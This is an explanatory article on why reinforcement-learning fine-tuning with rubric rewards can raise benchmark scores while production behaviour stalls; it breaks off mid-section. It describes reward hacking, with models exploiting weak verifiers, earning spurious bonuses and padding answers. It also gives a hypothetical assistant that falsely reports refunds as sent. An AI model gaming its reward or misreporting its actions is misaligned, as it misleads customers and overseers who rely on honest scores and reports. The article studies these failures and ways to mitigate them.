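# Why reinforcement-learning fine-tuning can score well on benchmarks and fail in production

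## What the failure looks like and the concepts needed to explain it

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning is further training for a language model that already works. The model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and a training step makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies use it to adapt general models to particular jobs such as customer support or data analysis. They usually judge the result on a benchmark, a stored set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The benchmark score is called an offline score because no live users are involved. Sometimes a model with a much better offline score does no better, or does worse, on real requests. Several different faults can cause this, and they need different repairs.

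### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. An online retailer has a language model that answers customers and can issue refunds through the company's software. Its engineers collect 500 past conversations, write a list of scoring criteria for each, and train the model with RL on 400 of them. The model's average score on the other 100 rises from 61% to 84%, and the retailer deploys it to customers.

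In the first week, a customer asks for a refund on a gift, but the buyer has died and the card used to pay for it no longer exists. None of the 500 conversations resembles this, and the model replies politely with the standard refund procedure, which doesn't help. Two days later, another team renames one argument of the refund function from `order_id` to `order_ref`. The model receives the new name in the tool description but keeps using the old one, so every refund fails. At the weekend, the payment service slows down and requests to it time out. This never happened during training, and the model sends customers messages saying that their money is on its way. On Monday, the engineers rerun the benchmark, and the score is still 84%.

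### How the training turns scores into behaviour

The list of criteria is a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, attach one to each prompt. Every criterion has a weight, and an answer either meets the criterion (c = 1) or does not (c = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

In their experiments, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. The version that adds up the criteria by this formula weighted essential ones at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. Suppose the retailer's rubric for a late parcel has one of each: the model looks up the order before answering (1.0), gives a date for the refund (0.7) and apologises (0.3).

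A verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion. It can be a program, such as one that searches the log for an order lookup, or another language model acting as a judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists verifiers alongside language-model judges and reward models, whereas NVIDIA's practical guide to RL for agents counts all three as verifiers. The broader sense is more convenient. The verifier's output is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the quality the retailer wants.

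Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common RL method for this setting, and NVIDIA recommends it as a default where a verifier is available. One round of training runs like this:

1. The training software draws a prompt from the training set.
2. The model writes a group of separate attempts at it. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 per prompt.
3. The verifier scores every attempt.
4. The software converts each score into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse that attempt did than the rest of its group.
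5. The software adjusts the model's weights so that text like the attempts with positive advantages becomes more probable, and text like those with negative advantages less so.

The advantage of an attempt is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

In one example, the model makes four attempts at the late-parcel prompt. Attempt A meets all three criteria and earns 1.0. Attempt B includes the order lookup and describes the parcel's status but gives no date or apology, so it earns 0.5. Attempt C includes an apology and a firm refund date but no lookup, so it also earns 0.5. Attempt D meets none of the criteria and earns 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so A's advantage is +1.41, D's is −1.41, and B's and C's are both zero.

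B is curt but true, while C gives a customer a date that nobody has checked. The rubric's weights happen to give them the same score, so this round of training doesn't favor either one.

The formula also provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group earns the same score, because each reward then equals the mean. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), an account by Microsoft engineers of a model that suggests code edits as a programmer types, describes a close relative of GRPO that discards such tasks on purpose. The engineers sampled eight attempts per task and kept only tasks with a pass rate between a floor of 20% to 50%, depending on the kind of data, and a ceiling of 90% to 95%. For the same reason, RL is limited in what it can teach a model that never succeeds at a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a model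 cannot already format a valid request to a piece of software, RL will not teach it how. The guide advises investing first in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.

An advantage compares attempts at the same prompt, made with the tools and services in the training setup. It provides no information about prompts outside the training set or about failures of services that always worked during training. The model may improve in those conditions, but only if what it learned generalises.

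### Tool calls

The retailer's model acts by writing text. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a function for software to run and gives its arguments. The function's schema specifies the arguments' names, types and nesting. The harness is the software that presents the available tools to the model, checks each call, runs it and returns the result.

After the renaming, the schema for the refund function requires a text argument `order_ref` and a number `amount`. This call is valid:

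```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_ref": "A1043", "amount": 25.00}}
```

This one is malformed, because it has an argument that the schema does not declare and lacks one that the schema requires:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund", "arguments": {"order_id": "A1043", "amount": 25.00}}
```

The second call was correct a week earlier. A call can also be malformed in a simpler way, such as missing a closing bracket, so that the harness cannot parse it. A wrong call is a different fault, because it can be well formed. If the model writes a well-formed request to refund somebody else's order, the request passes the format check and the refund is paid.

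### What can change between the benchmark and live traffic

The bereaved customer is a case of covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. The right way to handle such a request did not change at launch, but the training data contained no requests like it. New products and new groups of customers shift the mix, and the model itself can too. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses users who change their prompts in response to the system they are using, and concludes that a benchmark comparison alone is not sufficient to predict the result of a live A/B test. The benchmark compares the old and new models on the same prompts, while the A/B test assigns users at random to one model or the other and compares each model on the prompts users write in response to it.

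Concept drift is a change in the correct answer to the same input. Suppose the retailer cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14. A customer who asks "can I still send this back?" after three weeks should now be told no. The model still says yes, and the benchmark's stored rubric still rewards that answer, so a model that follows the new limit will lose points.

Real data do not always show which of the two has happened. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained social chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger using reward models, which learn from human annotators to predict which of two replies people will prefer. A reward model whose training data ended with a batch from September 2024 picked the annotators' choice in 72.5% of pairs from that batch. On three later batches, its accuracy was between 56% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The drop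 could come from new kinds of conversation or from changed preferences about the old kinds. Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant, so changed instructions are an unlikely cause, but the accuracy figures are not enough to tell the other two explanations apart.

The renamed argument and the timeout are changes to the environment. Customers ask for the same things and should get the same outcomes, but the model's actions now have different effects. Researchers can reproduce such changes. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tests models on renamed tools, for example changing `calculate_distance_by_coords` to `calculate_separation_via_positions`, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes tools fail at random during training. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) sorts 22 kinds of disturbance by the part of the interaction they affect: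 what the agent observes, the action it takes, the reward, or the transition from one state to the next.

A single event can cause all of these changes at once. When the retailer launches a subscription service, customers ask new questions, the correct answers to existing questions about cancellation change, and the retailer updates its billing software.

### What "overfit to the benchmark" leaves open

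In the textbook sense, a model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples and then does badly on fresh examples from the same source. The retailer's model in the hypothetical case did not do this, since its score rose by 23 points on 100 held-out conversations from the same source as the 400 training ones. People often still say that a model like this overfit to the benchmark, because they also use the phrase for at least three other explanations.

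One possibility is that the model learned to game the reward, which raised its score without improving its answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that creates an empty spreadsheet file to pass a check that the file exists. In *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book about RL training runs that went wrong, Verma (2026) mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Shan and Shao call this overfitting, but to a brittle rubric rather than to training examples. If this is the retailer's problem, people who read the answers will find those that scored 84% not much better than those that scored 61%.

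Another possibility is that the answers did improve, but only on a narrow range of requests. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others from the same pool. The model scored 35.9% when trained with rubrics as the reward, and 23.9% when the reward came from a judge that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10. The gain is large, but the test was in-distribution, meaning that it drew from the same mix of requests as the training data, so it doesn't show how the model would do on a different mix. The improvement isn't necessarily narrow, though. A separate model that they trained with science rubrics beat the same kind of baseline by a relative 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with no rubric.

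The Copilot engineers measured the effect of narrow training on live users. They had trained a model mainly to suggest edits near the cursor and further away, while a separate model completed the code at the cursor. Because the new model's output format could also express completions, they removed the completion model and had the new one do both jobs without additional training. Accepted suggestions per user fell by 22.45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 points either way. Completion makes up more than 70% of the opportunities for an edit, and it was a different job from the one the model had mainly been trained to do. Nothing suggests that the model had lost the skills it was trained for.

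The remaining explanation is a gap in the test. The retailer's benchmark contains no timeouts, so a model that handles them well and a model that falsely reports a successful refund can both score 84%. The offline gain may be real and even broad, but it isn't evidence either way about timeouts. A useful check is to run the pre-RL model through the same timeouts. If it fails just as often, RL did not cause the failure, and the benchmark would also have missed it before RL, when the model scored 61%.

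More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model, so it makes sense to check the others even after finding one that fits. If the model is gaming the reward, the reward needs to be improved, and extra training data will not help much while the reward still favors the wrong behavior. If the model's skill is too narrow, the model needs broader training. If the test misses a kind of failure, it needs new cases before anyone can tell whether the model needs work too.

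### Published cases that come close

No published case appears to document the whole pattern, in which a model improves on a rubric benchmark after RL and then fails in production because of unforeseen requests, changed tools, service errors and malformed calls. The evidence covers the parts of this pattern separately, but two industrial accounts follow a model far enough to be worth comparing with the hypothetical one.

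Of the two examples, Meta's more closely matches the gap between offline and live results. Nie and colleagues report on V12, the twelfth version of the chat model. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model rated V12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50% to 65% typical of successful versions. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%, and engagement breadth barely changed. Meta kept its evaluation conversations separate from its training conversations, so memorised prompts cannot explain the high win rate. The team attributes the failure to RL pushing the model into regions where the reward model was unreliable.

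Offline results had already given reason for concern, as V12's win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%, below the 50% that would indicate parity. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two rates as a warning sign. The other seven versions released after the public launch all improved engagement. The case differs from the retailer's in important ways, since the reward came from learned preferences rather than a rubric, the live measure was engagement rather than correct service, and tool calls played no reported part in the decline.

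The reward in the Copilot account is closer to a rubric. A language-model judge applies 14 quality criteria, and rule-based checks reject malformed edits. RL raised offline scores. On one code-completion benchmark, the model solved 53.9% of multi-line tasks after SFT and 75.9% after two stages of RL. Earlier in the project, two candidate models met the quantitative criteria on the offline benchmarks and in a live A/B test. Further testing then found overly frequent suggestions, insertions in the wrong place and duplicated code, and the team kept working on the model instead of releasing either candidate. The team caught this failure before general release, and the system writes code patches rather than tool calls. The case also doesn't fit neatly with a simple contrast between misleading benchmarks and reliable production data, because the live metrics didn't reveal the bad edits either.

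## How a rubric score can rise without better answers

A rubric should be harder to exploit than the learned reward model behind Meta's V12, because anyone can read the rubric's criteria and check them one at a time. But a verifier still has to judge every attempt against every criterion, and training makes whatever it credits more common, including answers it credits by mistake. If the rubric omits something important, even a perfect verifier will reward the wrong answers.

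### How one wrong credit changes the training

Besides the qualities that an answer should have, some rubrics list faults, such as inventing a delivery date. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give faults negative weights, and an answer earns the size of that weight by avoiding the fault:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + size of the weights of faults avoided) / (total size of all weights)

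The result always lies between 0 and 1. All the weights in the paper's experiments are positive, so the reward in those experiments is again the weighted share of criteria met.

Suppose the retailer's engineers decide that a refund date alone isn't enough. The criterion worth 0.7 now requires the reply to give the date and say that the money will go back to the original card. The order lookup still counts for 1.0 and the apology for 0.3. The model makes two attempts. Attempt E includes the lookup, the date and the card but no apology, so it scores 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85. Attempt F includes the lookup, the date and an apology but doesn't mention the card, so it should score 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. But the verifier finds the date and credits the whole criterion, so F scores 1.0.

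| Attempt | Correct reward | Correct advantage | Reward with the wrong credit | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.85 | +1 | 0.85 | −1 |
| F | 0.65 | −1 | 1.00 | +1 |

GRPO only compares replies within a group, so one wrongly given credit reverses the update, and training makes the less informative reply more likely. If the verifier had inflated both rewards by the same amount, subtracting the group mean would have removed the error. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes the same reversal and warns that, if it recurs across many prompts, a model can learn to write generic statements where the rubric requires specific information or actions.

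Splitting the criterion helps in this case. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instruct the model that writes their rubrics to split most criteria that contain "and". If the date and the card are worth 0.35 each, a correct verifier scores E at 0.85 and F at 0.825, and no half-met criterion is left to misjudge. The margin is small because the apology now almost makes up for the missing card. Such trade-offs are a general weakness of adding up separate criteria.

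### Training against a weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, measured how much verifier errors matter over whole training runs. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, 19,800 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. In each domain they trained the model twice, changing only the verifier. One run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and substantially more expensive to run.

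To check the results, a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers using the same rubrics and scoring formula. Any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's therefore had to come from how they judged individual criteria. The panel's grades were not used in training.

They summarise the gap with an exploitation rate. A new credit is a criterion that the verifier marks as met at one checkpoint but did not mark as met 25 training steps earlier. The rate is the share of new credits that the whole panel rejects:

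exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If the verifier gives ten new credits of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. The table shows this rate for each of the four runs. It also shows how often each verifier agreed with the panel's majority vote on answers from the model before training, and how often it gave credit that the majority would have refused.

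| Verifier | Domain | Agreement with panel | Wrong credits, as a share of all judgments | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed at 19–28% |

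A verifier that agrees with the panel more than 80% of the time may still not be good enough for RL. Much of that agreement comes from correctly marking criteria as unmet when an untrained model plainly fails them, while RL concentrates on the cases where the verifier marks a criterion as met.

Training with the weak verifier did improve the model at first. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing. Larger models had the same problem. In the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of the same model, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

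The exploitation rate probably rises in part because the model runs out of genuine improvements, so the verifier's random errors make up a larger share of new credits. Random errors can't explain the whole increase, because they would remove credits about as often as they add them, and the verifier's total score would not keep rising.

The team also tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but its published scores give about 19%. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450. On this benchmark, the weak verifier led to a smaller improvement, but the model still finished well above its starting score.

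Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments per domain, using macro-F1, which weights recognising passes and recognising failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier, scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. They treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. That is reasonable for the weak verifier, but some of the strong verifier's rejected credits may be the panel's own mistakes.

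Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) also provide evidence that does not depend on one grader being better than another. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because they had added the bonus themselves, they knew how much of the reward was spurious. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to earn the bonus, and the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell.

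On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers. A bonus of 0.5 on a reward of this size is a large and unusually consistent flaw, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how often ordinary judges are this easy to exploit.

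### What the verifiers got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the verifier's and the panel's explanations and described in a sentence why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into groups.

In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the verifier passed an answer that included only some of them, as it did with attempt F's missing card. In another 34.6%, the answer never stated the required content and the verifier inferred it. For example, a reply saying "your refund is on its way" might pass a criterion that requires confirmation of a cancelled order. The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, where the answer addressed the right topic or a related concept without making the required claim. For example, a general explanation of refunds might pass a criterion that requires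 the date of this customer's refund.

Under the grading instructions, verifiers were to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Even so, their most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one condition and ignoring another. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Upgrading the verifier should therefore reduce the number of these mistakes, but engineers reading transcripts would still look for the same kinds.

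### Deciding when to stop training

Grading every criterion with three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. It compares the model's behaviour with and without the rubric in view:

1. The software gives the model a prompt together with its rubric, and the model writes ten answers.
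2. The software calculates how probable each answer is under the model when the rubric is present, as an average log-probability per token, the small unit of text that the model processes.
3. It repeats the calculation for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. It subtracts the figure from step 2 from the figure in step 3 and averages the differences over 300 prompts.

gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

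The gap is normally negative. As it moves towards zero, the model becomes more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it. Answers written with the rubric are a demanding standard. On medical prompts, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when it could see the rubric and only 0.25 when it couldn't. Training against the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

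Within each run, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap peaked partway through training and then stalled or reversed. The verifier's own score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not be used to decide when to stop early. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across all three model sizes, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the verifier's score peaked. The improvement is modest, but calculating the gap takes little compute.

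The gap measures how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't reveal a problem with the rubric itself. In both runs with the strong verifier, the gap kept moving towards zero until training ended, which looked like steady progress.

### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Mahmoud and colleagues then examined the medical run with the strong verifier more closely. They showed the panel pairs of answers to 500 prompts, one from the tuned model and one from the original. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges had no rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain why:

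| Quality | Original model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The tuned model's answers covered more material, but they contained more false claims and were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters instead of 2,086.

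A plausible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' total weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Over the run, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing any more medicine.

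This imbalance is hard to avoid because the retailer can list what a good refund reply should contain, but nobody can list every way one might mislead a customer. But the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not run the more direct test of training a second model on rubrics that put more weight on avoiding errors.

The judges without a rubric also had instructions, which were to rate qualities including conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. That preference is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the kind of answer that the rubric encouraged. The 78.4% figure might be lower with more neutral instructions.

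The effect was also smaller in other runs. On HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating given without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points while the model's benchmark score rose from about 0.21 to 0.31. In the science run with the strong verifier, the overall rating fell by 0.31, and judges without a rubric still preferred the tuned model on 37.6% of prompts. Better verification helped here too. Under the weak verifier, overall ratings fell about twice as far in medicine and five times as far in science.

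*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar comparison by a separate team, using other models. Two judges that saw no rubric compared Qwen3-4B models trained on rubrics in four domains with the untrained model. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model 65.7% of the time and the other 93.6%. In science, the judges disagreed, preferring the untrained model 1.2% and 90.3% of the time. For writing and dialogue, both preferred the trained model. The reversal in medicine therefore seems real, but it is not a general result of training on rubrics. The science figures also show how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of judge.

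These experiments all used fairly small models answering questions in text. Mahmoud and colleagues covered two domains and trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. None of the models called tools or served customers. The experiments still give the retailer reason to think that a rise from 61% to 84% on a rubric, even on held-out conversations, could overstate how much the replies have improved. Grading a sample with a stronger verifier would help to find credit that was wrongly given, and comparing replies without the rubric would help to find qualities that it leaves out.

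### Refining the rubric before training

*RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before RL begins, because methods that act during training leave those defects in place. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this a year earlier and gave a theoretical argument about which defects matter most.

Zhang and colleagues start from a common form of RL fine-tuning that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, this multiplier is about 55 times larger for an answer with a reward of 0.9 than for one with a reward of 0.5. Reward errors among the highest-scoring answers therefore have much larger effects than errors among poor ones. Under simplified assumptions about how quality varies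 between answers, they calculate that a reward which ranks only the top 10% correctly can come close to the best possible result.

Many rubrics are bad at distinguishing between strong answers, which often meet the same criteria and tie. In the proposed method, a language model (GPT-4.1) compares two strong answers, identifies what distinguishes them and adds that to the rubric. The method then rescores all the candidate answers and repeats the process with the new top two. In one medical example, two answers identified a dangerous blood clot near the brain, and both scored 18 out of 20. The refined rubric included new criteria for urgent imaging and for other nerves that might be affected. Only one answer met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

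Refining the rubrics also improved the training results. With the initial rubrics for health questions, the trained model beat Qwen3-8B in 21.7% of comparisons and scored 0.300 on HealthBench. With rubrics refined on four pairs of strong and varied answers, it won 34.4% of comparisons and scored 0.351. SFT alone achieved 25.8% and 0.300, so RL with the unrefined rubrics offered no advantage over imitating good answers. The quality of the comparison answers also mattered. Refining the rubrics on a single pair from a weaker model left the win rate almost unchanged, at 22.4%, and slightly lowered the HealthBench score.

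The win rates need some caution because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to remove disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge, but it means that training partly fitted the models to the judge's preferences. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, which makes the smaller gain there more convincing.

The refined rubrics were still poor at choosing between two good answers, the task they were designed for. The initial rubrics picked the same winner as GPT-4.1 in 40.3% of cases. Refinement on four strong pairs raised this to 49.2%, and on four strong and varied pairs to 47.9%. These figures count ties as errors, so they aren't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing. They also fit the theory only loosely, since the rubrics refined on the more varied pairs were less accurate but produced the better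 model. In longer training runs, performance held up much longer with the refined rubrics but eventually declined too.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric itself unchanged, but at each training step it ignores a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all attempts in a group on the same criteria, so the comparisons stay fair. If the model learns to open every reply with a tidy summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation, the summary earns nothing on the steps where that criterion is missing.

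A simple calculation suggests why randomly dropping rubric criteria might work. Suppose dropout removes each criterion with a probability of 0.5, and two answers each lead their group by 4 points of rubric weight. One has its whole lead on a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. After dropout, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion than for an answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues present this as motivation and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

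They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, they also graded answers to unfamiliar prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. The medical test was the hard portion of HealthBench, and the science test was ResearchQA, a set of questions about research topics. Without dropout, the medical test score rose to 72% when graded by GPT-4o-mini, but when graded by Sonnet it peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

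| Stronger judge's score | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best checkpoint | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average of steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best checkpoint | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average of steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout made little difference to the best scores. It mainly slowed the decline afterwards, which was still large. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 with about 30% dropout and 16.4 with about 50%. In medicine without dropout, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the stronger judge did not on 40.4% of all criteria, and 50% dropout reduced this only to 37.2%. Also in medicine, 60% dropout led to a lower late score (27.7) than no dropout. A refinement that drops similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the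 same trick, added 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

Nearly all of these figures come from single runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical model, which Yang and colleagues trained twice with 50% dropout. One run had a late score of 26.2 and the other 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. Since two runs of the same method differed by three points, the larger model's two-point gain in medicine is hard to distinguish from chance, though the seven-point gain in science is more persuasive.

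The peak scores also allow a rough comparison between dropout and stopping training early. In science, the model without dropout scored 67.5 at its best checkpoint, about ten points above the late average with dropout. Choosing the best checkpoint after the fact inflates its score slightly, but probably not by ten points. Stopping early requires some way to recognise the peak, such as occasional grading by a stronger judge or the self-internalization gap. Dropout is more useful when neither is available, or as protection against training for too long.

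Using a second judge throughout training produced a similar partial improvement. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) keeps GPT-4o-mini's rubric score as the reward but adjusts each attempt's influence according to how far that score differs from a second model's assessment, made without the rubric. A third model, not used in training, scored the resulting answers at 0.317, compared with 0.271 for ordinary GRPO. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and the third model rejected fell from 24.6% to 22.0%.

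## Requests that the rubric did not anticipate

Dropping criteria at random or adding a second judge can limit the damage from a flawed rubric, but neither adds new kinds of request to the training set. In production, a model also receives out-of-rubric inputs, which are requests for which no criterion describes the right response. The retailer's rubrics make four assumptions, any of which can be wrong: the customer has said clearly what they want, an answer exists, the model has the tools to act on it, and a full reply is welcome.

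| Kind of request | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A customer who has ordered two blue jackets writes "cancel the blue jacket" | Asks which one |
| Unanswerable | A customer asks what a coat will cost in next winter's sale | Explains that the price isn't set yet |
| No suitable tool | A customer wants a new delivery address, but the model can only look up orders and issue refunds | Admits this and passes the request to a person |
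| Short answer or refusal | A customer asks whether an order has shipped, or asks for another customer's address | Gives one sentence, or declines |

The bereaved customer's request belongs in the third row. The request was clear and a refund was due, but the model had no tool for paying the refund to a different account.

### Why training favours an answer

Suppose the message about the blue jacket is in the training set, with a rubric written as if the customer had ordered only one. The criteria are to confirm the cancellation, give a refund date and apologise. A reply that asks which jacket the customer means meets none of them and scores 0, so GRPO makes asking less likely. If the message isn't in the training set, training doesn't directly discourage asking about it, but the model can carry over the habit of answering at once from other prompts.

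Training on questions with one correct answer has a similar effect. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In eight attempts at a hard question, the model guesses right once, guesses wrong six times and admits once that it doesn't know. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the lucky guess has an advantage of +2.65, while the six wrong guesses and the admission each have an advantage of −0.38. Training therefore discourages admitting ignorance as much as guessing wrong, and strongly encourages the lucky guess.

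A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs λ and an admission scores 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect this reward from answering:

expected reward = p − λ(1 − p)

Answering raises the expected score only when p is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

The penalty is hard to set in practice. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes GRPO runs with this reward on grade-school maths problems, using a small model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. The break-even penalty at that accuracy is about 2.3. At a quarter of that level, the trained model declined to answer 1% of held-out problems in one run and 3% in another, compared with 2% before training. At four times the break-even level, it declined even problems it had always solved. Part of the difficulty is that accuracy changes during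 training. In one run it rose past the threshold within 40 steps, and the model kept answering.

### When more content makes an answer worse

Training on a rubric can also make a model say too much. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* distinguishes a medical answer's coverage from its appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, the kind of score that rubric training optimises. Appropriateness is the score on a different set of HealthBench criteria, written by practising physicians and held out of training. These criteria test whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

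The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the usual weighted sum of criteria. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." One of the two physician criteria required a referral that was urgent enough without being alarmist or too wordy. The other required the reply to either ask for the missing details or give advice for each likely situation. The trained model's 10,890-character reply met neither criterion.

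To find out what affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a checklist item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as the reward changed when they reworded an answer without changing its meaning. A few extra mentions of checklist items can therefore offset a missing recommendation.

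Appropriateness fell with every judge, but how far it fell depends heavily on the judge. The main figures come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose agreement with physicians (0.62) was close to the physicians' agreement with each other (0.65), though it was weaker on complex responses. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8.

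### Scoring criteria in groups

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets everything in it:

reward = total weight of groups fully met / total weight of all groups

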